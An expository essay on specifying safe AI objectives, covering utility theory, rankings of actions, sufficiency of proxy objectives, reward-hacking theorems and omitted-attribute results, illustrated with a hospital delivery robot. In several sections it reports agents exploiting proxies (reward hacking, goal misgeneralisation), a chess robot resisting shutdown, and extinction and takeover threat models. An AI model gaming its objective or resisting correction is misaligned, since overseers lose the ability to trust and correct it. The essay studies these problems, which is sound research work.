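# Specifying safe agent behaviour without utility functions: sufficient objectives and rankings of actions

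## Outcomes, action sequences, utility functions and rankings

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions, such as a chess program or a robot that carries supplies round a building. Its designers have to specify which actions it should choose. They usually give it an objective, a quantity to make as large as possible, and let it work out how. They can instead give it a ranking of the things it might do, in which some are better than others but the comparison isn't based on a quantity. Both methods can go wrong. An objective leaves things out, and a capable agent will sacrifice those things if doing so raises its score. A ranking can have gaps or put the wrong action first. Researchers on safe specification study how much an objective must contain before an agent can safely pursue it, and whether a ranking of actions would work better. They draw mostly on decision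 theory, the study of how to choose rationally under uncertainty, and reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by rewarding them.

### One delivery, four ways to go about it

Take a hospital robot that must bring medicine from the pharmacy to a patient. It has four courses open to it.

| Action sequence | Time to delivery | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Long corridor | 9 minutes | No harm |
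| Through a ward during rounds | 5 minutes | Patients disturbed |
| Propping open a fire door | 3 minutes | Door left open |
| Staying put | No delivery | Patient goes without the medicine |

Suppose the designers score each course by the minutes it saves against the long corridor, and give nothing if the medicine never arrives. The corridor then scores 0, the ward 4, the fire door 6 and staying put 0. A robot that maximizes this score will prop open the fire door. A person asked to rank the four would put the corridor first, since nine minutes is soon enough and no one is worse off for it. The score also rates the corridor the same as not delivering at all. If the designers had told the robot to spend as few minutes as possible, it would have stayed in the pharmacy. Nothing would have malfunctioned in either case. The minutes are a *proxy objective*, which is the objective that designers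 give the agent to stand in for what they want.

An *action sequence*, or plan, is a list of actions that the agent takes in order. An *outcome* is the resulting state of the world, described without reference to how the agent brought it about. After the fire-door run, the outcome includes a delivered packet and an open fire door. An hour after the ward run, the patients may have settled again, and the hospital may look just as it would have if the robot had taken the corridor. The two routes would then differ only in their *history*, the full record of situations and actions from start to finish, which many papers call a trajectory. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), a study of which tasks rewards can describe, treats a trajectory as a list of pairs, each containing a state of the world and the action taken there.

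The same work defines a *policy* as a mapping from states to actions, such as "take the ward if rounds are over, otherwise the corridor". In a deterministic world, a policy and a starting state determine one action sequence and one history. If a trolley may or may not block the corridor, the same policy can lead to different histories, and a robot that follows a fixed action sequence may drive into the trolley.

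An *outcome-based objective*, which philosophers would call consequentialist, scores only outcomes. An *action-based objective* judges the actions themselves, as deontological ethics does. If the hospital adds the final position of every door to an outcome-based objective, the robot may still prop the fire door open and shut it afterwards. An action-based objective can forbid propping the door open, even if the robot later shuts it. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that safe instruction-following depends above all on a motivation to reject rogue options, and that this motivation applies to actions rather than to long-term outcomes.

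### Utility, expected utility and reward

A *utility function* assigns numbers to options such that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. "Expected" matters as soon as chance comes in. The expected utility of an act *A* is the utility of each possible outcome *o*, weighted by its probability if the agent does *A*, and added up:

EU(*A*) = Σ P_A(*o*) · U(*o*)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Getting wet has a utility of 0, staying dry while carrying an umbrella 5, and staying dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella has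 an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

So under uncertainty, ranking outcomes from best to worst is not enough to choose an action. Numbers that represent only an order are *ordinal*. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, for example, talc is 1 and topaz is 8, which means that topaz scratches talc, but the difference of 7 has no further meaning. Expected utility requires *cardinal* numbers, for which the sizes of the differences also matter, though the zero point and unit are set by convention, as they are for temperature.

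In reinforcement learning, a *reward function* gives a number at each step, and the agent maximises the expected sum. Later rewards are usually discounted, so the sum is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) starts from the "reward hypothesis", which underlies much of the field and holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising such a sum. For the hospital robot, the reward might be −1 for every minute the patient is still waiting. Over an hour, without discounting, the total is −9 if the robot takes the corridor, −5 if it goes through the ward, −3 if it uses the fire door and −60 if it stays put. This breaks the tie between delivering slowly and not delivering, but the robot still goes through the fire door because that route has the highest total.

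### Writing the objective and getting a system to adopt it

A robot can end up at the fire door even if its objective is good. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes *goal misspecification*, where the training objective fails to capture what the designers intend, from *goal misgeneralisation*, where the system learns a goal that looks right in training but turns out to be wrong in use. It illustrates misgeneralisation with a game-playing agent that receives a reward if and only if it collects a coin. The reward is correct, but collecting the coin was closely correlated with reaching the end of the level during training, and the agent learned to go to the end of the level.

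*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes several systems that competently pursued an unintended goal. In one, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, with a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative one for each mistake. During training, an expert bot that knew the order was present, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then swapped in a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent skilfully avoided obstacles as it followed the new bot and was penalised repeatedly, although its inputs included its past rewards. It would have scored higher by standing still. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck. They count that as a loss of capability, since it was no longer pursuing any goal competently. In another test, agents trained on short episodes full of monsters kept collecting protective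 shields after the monsters were gone, but training on longer episodes stopped this.

The two problems need different remedies. More varied training may help a system to adopt the intended goal, but it does not help a hospital that wrote down the wrong one. Whether an objective contains enough detail, and whether a ranking of actions would serve better, are questions about the specification. They arise even if the system adopts exactly what it receives. The answers matter most in that case, because nothing else would prevent a flawed specification from producing flawed behaviour.

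### Rankings

A *total ordering* is a ranking in which any two options can be compared. A *partial ordering* can leave some pairs uncompared. A nurse might rank the corridor above a robot's other routes, yet have no view on whether disturbing a ward is better or worse than leaving a fire door open. This is different from indifference, because an exactly indifferent nurse would prefer the ward route if it became ten seconds faster, while a nurse with no view would still have none. The robot can still choose a route, since the corridor ranks first. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* includes partial orderings of policies or trajectories among the ways a person can state a task, along with the simpler method of naming a set of acceptable policies.

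A *lexicographic ordering* ranks options by the first criterion and uses later ones only to break ties, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. A hospital could rank deliveries by harm first, and by how many minutes they take only when they are equally harmless.

Once its options are scored or ranked, the robot still needs a *choice rule* to pick one. The obvious rule is to take the top option, but there are others.

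Rankings and utility functions differ little when the set of options is finite and no chance is involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that an ordinal utility function can represent preferences over such a set exactly when they are complete and transitive. The proof is little more than numbering the options by rank, with 4 for the corridor, 3 for the next option, and so on. The numbers 100, 3, 2 and 1 would do equally well, since only their order matters. Rankings and utility functions differ more when some pairs of options are left uncompared or when the options are gambles.

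### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The central result for gambles comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. They considered preferences over *lotteries*, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities, and laid down four axioms.

- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
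- **Transitivity.** If B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** If B is at least as good as A, it remains so when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third thing.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes whose expected value ranks the lotteries just as the agent does. The function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

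The proof constructs a utility function from the agent's preferences. Suppose a hospital manager prefers the corridor to the ward and the ward to the fire door. The corridor is assigned utility 1 and the fire door 0. By continuity, the manager finds some gamble between those two as good as the ward for certain. If that gamble gives a three-quarters chance of the corridor, the ward gets utility 0.75. Independence then allows every outcome in a complicated lottery to be replaced by its equivalent gamble between best and worst. This reduces the lottery to a single gamble between the two, in which the chance of the best outcome equals the lottery's expected utility.

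All four axioms have critics. Completeness seems doubtful when the options are very different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Continuity implies that a small enough chance of even the most terrible outcome can be worth taking for a modest gain. Many people say they would not risk their lives for ten dollars, yet they cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death. Continuity is the most important axiom to examine for anyone who wants an *absolute prohibition*, a ban that no amount of benefit can outweigh.

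In the 1950s, the economist Maurice Allais devised a problem in which many people's choices violate independence. They prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with 33 chances in 100 of $2,500, 66 of $2,400 and one of nothing. Removing the 66 chances of $2,400 that both options share leaves a choice between 34 chances in 100 of $2,400 and 33 of $2,500. Many of the same people then choose the $2,500 lottery. No utility function fits both choices, but the people who make them do not seem obviously irrational.

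Even where the axioms hold, they don't determine which preferences are acceptable. A robot that likes open fire doors best of all can satisfy every axiom. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes this a main objection to expected utility theory as a standard for AI.

### Where the question comes from

Early writing on AI safety nonetheless took much from this theory. In March 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro told a conference in Memphis that any agent must behave as if it maximised expected utility or be open to exploitation. The transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), illustrates the point with a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes time and energy driving in circles. Omohundro argued that a machine able to rewrite itself would find and remove such flaws, becoming a rational economic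 agent. He then gave the example of a chess robot that resists being switched off because it can't win games while it is off. A decade later Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, could still write that studies of superintelligent systems had typically assumed a rational, utility-directed agent, a model first developed as an idealisation of human decision makers.

Rohin Shah, who later worked on the sphere experiment, challenged the assumption in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019). Shah recalled entering the field with the idea that the problem was to give an AI the "right" utility function. The writing on AI risk that Shah had read assumed that a superintelligent agent must be maximising some utility function over the long-term future. Writers seldom stated this assumption, but they drew inferences that made sense only if it held, which made it hard to notice and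 harder to question. Shah answered that an algorithm, however intelligent the system, can select actions without searching through them and rating their consequences. Shah's companion piece, *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, adds that any behaviour fits some utility function, so finding one that fits an agent's behaviour doesn't show whether the agent is dangerous.

Shah proposed looking for alternatives to goal-directed systems, such as systems that follow instructions with common sense, or that infer and obey human norms. He did not claim to know how to build a powerful system of this kind, and expected economic pressure to favour goal-directed ones by default. In the discussion under *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, the researcher Wei Dai replied that goal-directed agents come with an existing body of theory and with economic efficiency "for free", and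 judged the two approaches about equally unpromising. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defended a version of the older view. Even so, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found in 2024 that the dominant alignment methods still modelled human preferences as a utility or reward function.

Shah worried that this framing tempts people to say "if you get the goal even slightly wrong, then you're in big trouble". Shah thought the warning was probably true of a system that can maximise any function its designers write down. There are proofs about how much such a function can leave out before the trouble starts.

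## When an objective is detailed enough to be safe

To prove that an objective contains enough detail, one first has to say what "enough" means. Let Π be the set of policies open to an agent, and let A be the subset that its designers find acceptable. An objective G is *sufficient* if every policy that maximises it lies in A:

argmax G(π) ⊆ A, taken over all π in Π

The word "every" matters because the agent may break ties in any way. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat a failure of this condition as a possible defect in a specification. They add that an incomplete specification is not necessarily unsafe, since the danger of an omission depends on the task, the environment and the available actions. A defect also does not guarantee an accident, because the agent may happen to choose an acceptable policy or a safeguard may intervene.

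Designers could demand more than sufficiency, which only requires the objective's best policy to be acceptable. The strongest demand is that the objective give every policy the same utility as the designers do, apart from the choice of zero and unit. A weaker demand is that it rank the policies in the same order, and a still weaker one is that it have the same best policy. An objective that meets one of these demands also meets all the weaker ones, including sufficiency, as long as the designers' favourite policy is acceptable.

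Suppose the hospital manager values the robot's four courses at 10, 4, 2 and 0, and would accept either the corridor or the ward.

| Objective | Corridor | Ward | Fire door | Staying put | Strongest demand it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's utilities, doubled, plus 5 | 25 | 13 | 9 | 5 | Same utilities |
| Same order, different gaps | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | Same ranking |
| One point for taking the corridor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Same best policy |
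| Minutes saved, less 10 for an open fire door | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 | Acceptable best policy |
| Minutes saved | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 | None |

An objective that counts the minutes saved and subtracts 10 for an open fire door is crude. It leaves out the disturbance to patients and rates a slow delivery no higher than no delivery. It is still sufficient, because it leads the robot to go through the ward, which the manager finds acceptable.

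If the ward closes for cleaning, the same objective is no longer sufficient. Taking the corridor and staying put both score 0, which is now the highest possible score, so the robot can achieve it without ever leaving the pharmacy. The objective also fails if the robot learns to call the lift away from a patient on the way to surgery, because it then arrives in two minutes and saves seven, against four for the ward. Anyone claiming that an objective is sufficient therefore has to state which environments and what level of capability the claim covers. Extra options can easily lower the score that the manager would give, even though, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, options that carry no penalty can never lower the best score an agent can reach.

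### When a higher proxy score can't make things worse

Sufficiency concerns only the policies at the top. Training may never reach them, since it tends to move a system through a series of better-scoring policies and may stop anywhere along the way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, therefore looked for proxies that are safe to improve by any amount. They call a proxy and a true reward function *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

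J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the expected total reward. If there is no such pair, the two functions are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy can also ignore differences in the rooms' values without harm. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning only the kitchen.

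The cleaning robot has only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. Unhackable proxies become much rarer once an agent can also act at random. The hospital objective with different gaps ranks all four courses in the same order as the manager does. But suppose the robot tosses a coin, taking the corridor on heads and the fire door on tails. The manager values this policy at 6 and the ward at 4. Under the objective, the coin toss also scores 6, but the ward scores 8, so switching from the coin toss to the ward raises the robot's score and leaves the manager worse off.

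Skalse and colleagues proved that some such reversal almost always exists. A policy's expected reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for taking that action in that state times how often the policy does so, with later visits discounted. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are these frequencies, a reward function is an even slope across the space. When two slopes face different ways, some direction from any point with room to move on all sides goes up one and down the other. The only exceptions are a flat slope, which makes all policies equal, and slopes that face the same way, which rank all policies identically. So when every random policy is available, a non-trivial proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, in which case it also gives them the same utilities, up to the choice of zero and unit. The same holds if we consider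 only policies that score close to the proxy's maximum, or only those that are almost deterministic.

The theorem does not apply to finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any such set, some unhackable proxy exists that neither ranks all the policies equally nor copies the true ranking. Their proof gradually changes the true reward function towards one that would reverse the order of a pair of policies, and stops when a pair first ties. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from this finite-set result, which is that the policies' frequencies must not all lie on one line. It also extends the analysis to agents that have the right reward function but wrongly predict the effects of their actions. Such errors can reverse the order of two policies just as a bad proxy can, and restricting the agent to a finite set of policies does not guarantee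 that a harmless error exists.

Skalse and colleagues infer that a reward function for a narrow task will always be hackable when the true reward is broad human values, and that alternatives to maximising reward may be more promising. But a hackable proxy can be sufficient. When the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy that counts each room as 1 is hackable, yet a robot that maximises it cleans the whole house. A robot that maximises the unhackable proxy that ignores the kitchen can leave the kitchen dirty.

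The researchers call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts policies that the agent would never find, such as one that solves climate change while the agent is learning to wash dishes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a weaker definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable only if the proxy's best policy earns less true reward than some reference policy. This is close to a test of sufficiency, with the reference policy as the minimum acceptable standard. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), which is about rewards for training, also connects reward hacking with bad outputs that score above the best one. A bad output with a middling score is harmful in a different way, because training can stall around it.

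### Can anyone specify harm completely?

Designers who want more than sufficiency might try to write down everything that counts as harm. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that this is impossible. Let O be the truth about which situations are harmful, and I the information in the specification. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain the truth is before anyone consults the specification. The mutual information I(O;I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem states that if the truth about harm is external to the specification, then

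I(O;I) < H(O)

According to the proof sketch, O contains information that the specification lacks, because O is external. A complete specification would determine O fully, so no specification is complete.

The first step comes close to assuming the conclusion. A description can be complete even when what it describes lies outside it. For example, a nurse's verdicts on the robot's four courses of action are external to the robot, but a list of four labels records them completely. To rule out such a list in general, the theorem needs another premise, for instance that harm takes more forms than any finite text can cover.

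Young also appeals to *semantic entropy*, a measure of how widely interpretations of a word vary. Doctors who must treat either five moderate injuries or one severe one may agree to "minimise harm" and still disagree about which choice does so. This difficulty is real, but the formal argument again infers too much when it concludes from the positive entropy of O that a specification must fall short. Positive entropy can sometimes be removed completely, as when a written record of a fair coin toss removes its one bit of entropy.

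Even a sound proof would not show that sufficient objectives are impossible. A robot that may use only the corridor needs no information about whether going through the ward or the fire door does harm. Young proposes the ratio of I(O;I) to H(O) as a measure of alignment, but this robot would behave well despite a low ratio. A system that classified every situation correctly except one could have a high ratio and still steer towards the situation it misclassified. Young's practical advice, to build systems that recognise uncertainty and act cautiously where it is high, makes sense without the theorem.

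### Goals pursued to the extreme

A more capable agent has more ways to exploit an objective, so it is unclear whether any objective would remain sufficient if capability had no limit. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) formulate the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, ends in human extinction. They call it Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the principle that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Their "goals" include commitments about actions as well as preferences about outcomes, so the hypothesis also covers action-based objectives. It leaves open how much optimisation would be needed, and they take no position on whether it is true. They ask what a mathematical model would have to include to test the usual argument for it.

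| Premise of the argument | What the model must include |
|---|---|
| People can't specify their values perfectly | Concepts such as "human" and "harm" that are not basic parts of the model |
| A wrong goal gives an agent reasons to disrupt its surroundings | An environment in which the agent can alter or dismantle almost anything |
| Extreme disruption kills everyone | Outcomes that represent human extinction |
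| A powerful agent gets round restrictions | At least one of: others who react to the agent, a way for it to copy itself, restrictions that are part of the environment, or dynamics unknown to its designer |

An environment with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" fails on the first premise, because the labels supply the distinction that a real specification would have to define. The fifth condition is that someone built or chose the model to represent the thing under study reasonably accurately. The rules of chess, for example, are a good model of the game but not of a war between medieval kingdoms.

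To answer rigorously, experts would also have to find strategies in the model and prove that they are near-optimal. Simple environments allow such proofs but tend to leave out the features the argument is about, and each added condition makes the proofs harder. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the dynamics behind extinction risk, whether or not the risk is real. By their standard, the cleaning robot example can't settle the question either, since its world contains three rooms and nothing to dismantle. Theorems about reward hacking show that proxies can diverge from true rewards, but showing that this would lead to extinction takes a further argument.

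### Are human values fragile?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued earlier, in *Value is Fragile*, that leaving out a single dimension of human value could make the future worthless. An AI with no notion of boredom, for example, might produce a future of endless repetition. *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation.

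Whether a slightly wrong objective is safe depends on what "slightly" means. *Formalizing the fragility of values* points out that small changes to an objective usually have small effects, but that putting a minus sign in front of a correct objective is a tiny change with the worst possible result. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, if an objective misjudges every feasible policy by at most ε, the policy it selects is at most 2ε worse than the best. At worst, the objective overrates the selected policy by ε and underrates the best one by ε. The objective is therefore sufficient if the designers accept every policy within 2ε of the best. However, the error must be at most ε for every feasible policy, and an error that looks small in tests may be much larger for the policies that optimisation reaches.

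*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, a post from Dovetail Research, examines weaker guarantees. In one example, two trains approach a junction with two switches. People assign a value of 0.9 to the state in which both trains go straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two states in which only one turns, and 0 to the crash that follows if both turn. An agent that agrees about the first three states but values the crash at 1 will cause the crash. This agent would pass a test that tolerates one error in four states. If people had valued the best state at 1, the top of the scale, the same error would only have produced a tie between that state and the crash. The more states people regard as perfect, the more errors it takes to make catastrophe certain.

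With a continuous range of states, limiting how often the agent's values may be wrong never rules out catastrophe, because some objective always stays within the limit yet values a tiny region around the worst state above all other states. An objective can also be unsafe even if it includes everything that people care about. This problem is separate from the theorems on omitted attributes. For example, a restaurant's owners and their agent may both value the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the agent trades them off at a different rate than the owners would, it may serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction altogether.

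So average accuracy is weak evidence of safety when an agent can search every state for the highest score. But *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* proves only that catastrophic objectives exist. It acknowledges that the spike is not natural, and it doesn't estimate how likely training is to produce such an objective. Its model also assumes that people align the agent once and then let it optimise without limit, with no chance to correct it.

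In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith accepts that slightly wrong long-term goals would ruin the future if an AI optimised them hard enough, but replies that nobody needs to build such an AI. To follow instructions safely, an AI has to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, just as an image classifier can be reliable enough to use even though specially constructed pictures fool it. This argument is less reassuring if the AI also has some long-term goals, since it may then find a harmful strategy that its other motivations don't rule out. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, and still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs to refuse power if their motivations are strange.

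### Many requirements instead of one objective

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose replacing the single proxy with a family of them. They start with a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. Many people roll through stop signs, so imitating them more closely does not always make the car drive better. Hazards are also rare, so a model that predicts ordinary driving on wide roads slightly better can have a better average score even if it is far worse at avoiding collisions.

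Their framework, Aligned-PAC, extends "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard theory of when success on examples carries over to new ones. Each proxy represents one requirement and has its own loss function ℓ, its own distribution D of situations and its own threshold τ for acceptable loss. The aim is to find a system h that minimises the probability of violating a requirement drawn at random from the family T:

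P[ E[ℓ(h, x)] > τ ], with (ℓ, D, τ) drawn from T and x drawn from D

A system gets no extra credit for exceeding a requirement. A hospital could require the robot to deliver within ten minutes and leave no fire door open. The fire-door route would then fail the second requirement, however many minutes it saved.

Designers can train a system on some requirements and test it on others. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate how much testing this takes. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and the designers draw 120 fresh requirements and test each in 35 situations. A system that violates more than 5% of all requirements by more than 0.1 then has at most a 5% chance of passing every test. The designers must stop changing the system before they test it. If they use the results to improve it, they need new tests.

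The proposal also includes a training method that repeatedly gives more weight to the requirements a system is failing. The method provably meets all the training requirements if a single system could meet them all by some margin and if each round of training succeeds. It produces a collection of models and picks one at random to act on each occasion, so the guarantee covers their average performance and not each individual model. It is not yet known how many requirements a system must train on before it will meet new ones.

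Passing the tests also doesn't make a system safe in every respect that matters. The few requirements it violates could include the one about pedestrians, unless the designers give that one enough weight. Every guarantee covers only the family of requirements they choose, so no amount of sampling will reveal that the system violates a requirement missing from that family. Even a thousand requirements may cover little if they are near-duplicates. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest using an AI agent to propose requirements and look for missing ones, but that agent may share blind spots with the system under test.

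## How omissions in an objective lead to bad outcomes, and how much detail would prevent them

An omission from an objective becomes dangerous when the agent can gain by neglecting what the designers left out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out what happens when the agent can always gain this way.

### When everything competes for the same resources

The model describes the world by L numerical attributes, and people's utility U rises with each of them. A constraint function C also rises with each attribute, and only states of the world in which C is at most zero are possible. When C equals zero, nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

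The designers give the agent a proxy objective that increases with some of the attributes and omits the rest. The agent then changes the world gradually, by any route, and its proxy score approaches the highest possible value. By Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Suppose one were still above its minimum. The agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute included in the proxy. Its score would rise, so the state would not be final. This holds however small the gain is, so an agent that optimises fully will give up any amount of an omitted attribute for the slightest improvement in an included one.

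Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

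Suppose that revenue and quality start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and none of them can fall below zero. If the system raises revenue and quality together and lowers the other two together, it passes through these states:

| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
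| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises with the proxy for the first half of the optimisation, and an agent that stopped at a proxy score of 10 would leave everyone as well off as the constraint allows. After that, utility falls as the proxy rises, and each further gain in the proxy reduces utility by more than the one before. In the final step, utility falls by 1.86 while the proxy rises by only 0.14, so engineers who watched only the proxy would see a curve that had almost levelled off.

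The final state can also be better than the starting state. If all four attributes had started at 1, the same agent would have raised utility from 4 to 14.1. Theorem 1 describes only where the agent ends up. Whether that is worse than the starting state depends on how good the starting state was and how bad the floors are.

### When the loss has no limit

In the example, the floors at zero limit the damage. Theorem 2 gives the exact condition under which lower floors would mean losses of any size. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of possible states worth at least u is *compact*, which means that it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. If and only if this condition holds, every proxy that omits an attribute eventually takes utility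 below any given level, provided the omitted attribute's floor is low enough.

The proof resembles that of Theorem 1. Because the set of possible states with utility at least u is compact, one of them has the highest proxy score. Starting from that state, the agent can lower an unmentioned attribute and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one. The new state has a higher score than any state with utility at least u, so its utility must be below u. If the agent's score keeps approaching the maximum, utility will therefore eventually fall below u and stay there. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy that an agent can push to its limit while utility keeps returning to u or above.

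Omissions do no harm if every unit of every attribute uses one unit of a budget and adds one unit of utility, however much of the attribute there already is. The agent can then exchange well-being for revenue forever without changing the total. Unlimited losses require trade-offs that get worse as the agent continues. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell express this through *sensitivity*, the utility that an attribute adds per unit of resources it uses. At the start of the recommendation example, the sensitivity of revenue is 0.5 and that of diversity is about 0.07, so shifting resources from diversity to revenue raises utility. When every attribute is at 5, every sensitivity is 0.1 and shifting resources no longer helps. Given some technical requirements, Theorem 2's condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity never increases as the attribute grows and eventually shrinks to nothing.

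Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation example doesn't quite fit Theorem 2, though they present it as a case of it. The model requires a constraint that rises with every attribute, but the example uses a sum of squares, which rises only when the attributes are above zero. Well-being of −5 would use up as much of the budget as well-being of 5, so the agent would stop lowering well-being at zero even without a floor, and the loss would be limited.

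The strongest assumption in the model is that lowering one attribute always makes room for the others. On a real platform, unhappy users may leave, which would reduce advertising revenue. An agent that maximised revenue would then have a reason to protect well-being even if its objective didn't include it. The theorems also assume that the agent optimises fully and that the proxy omits some attributes altogether. Including those attributes can help a lot, even at too low a weight. If the proxy counted diversity and well-being at a tenth of their proper weight, the recommendation system would end with a utility of 15.5 instead of 14.1, and at half their proper weight it would end with 19. This depends on the shape of the constraint, though. The restaurant serves as many meals as possible and abandons customer satisfaction even though its objective includes both.

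### Protecting what the objective omits, or changing the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. One is to score the full state of the world, so that the agent must keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting value while it improves the others. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain. But an agent that started from 1, 1, 7 and 7 under this rule could do nothing, because raising revenue or quality would take resources from diversity and well-being, so utility would stay at 16. The agent would also need to know which attributes to leave alone, and the original problem arose because the designers could not list them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect identifying these attributes to remain hard.

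The other remedy is to update the proxy. At regular intervals, people look at the world and then keep the objective, replace it or switch the agent off. Updates alone don't guarantee an improvement, because between two inspections the agent might destroy a great deal of well-being for a little extra revenue. If it could do that, the best guaranteed result is a gain of zero, from switching it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* agent, which lowers an unmentioned attribute only when this is necessary to raise a mentioned one. If the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities and the agent changes the world slowly enough between inspections, utility is sure to rise. In the recommendation example, people would choose revenue and quality, watch them approach 5, and stop the agent with utility close to 20.

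Combining the remedies brings the world to its best state. Each proxy contains the attributes with the highest and the lowest sensitivity, and the agent holds the others fixed. The recommendation system could first trade revenue against diversity until both reach 5, for a utility of 18, and then do the same with quality and well-being, for a utility of 20. This works only if people know at every inspection how much each attribute matters to them, and if the agent lets them change its objective. The designers in this model know what they want but can't put all of it into one objective.

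### A measure of how much the objective must contain

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures the necessary detail in bits. Counting attributes doesn't show how much work it would take to describe them. In the paper's model, a true reward function r* gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent receives a proxy r̂, learns how its environment works, and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The model treats both the true reward and the environment as random, since the agent knows neither at the outset.

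The mutual information I(r*; r̂) is the number of bits of information that the proxy r̂ contains about the true reward r*. Young applied this measure to harm, and Marklund and colleagues relate it to the effort of writing an objective. Suppose the designers send the agent a message of fixed length, which might contain code, a written constitution or a set of human choices, and the agent builds its proxy from this message. The message must be at least I(r*; r̂) bits long.

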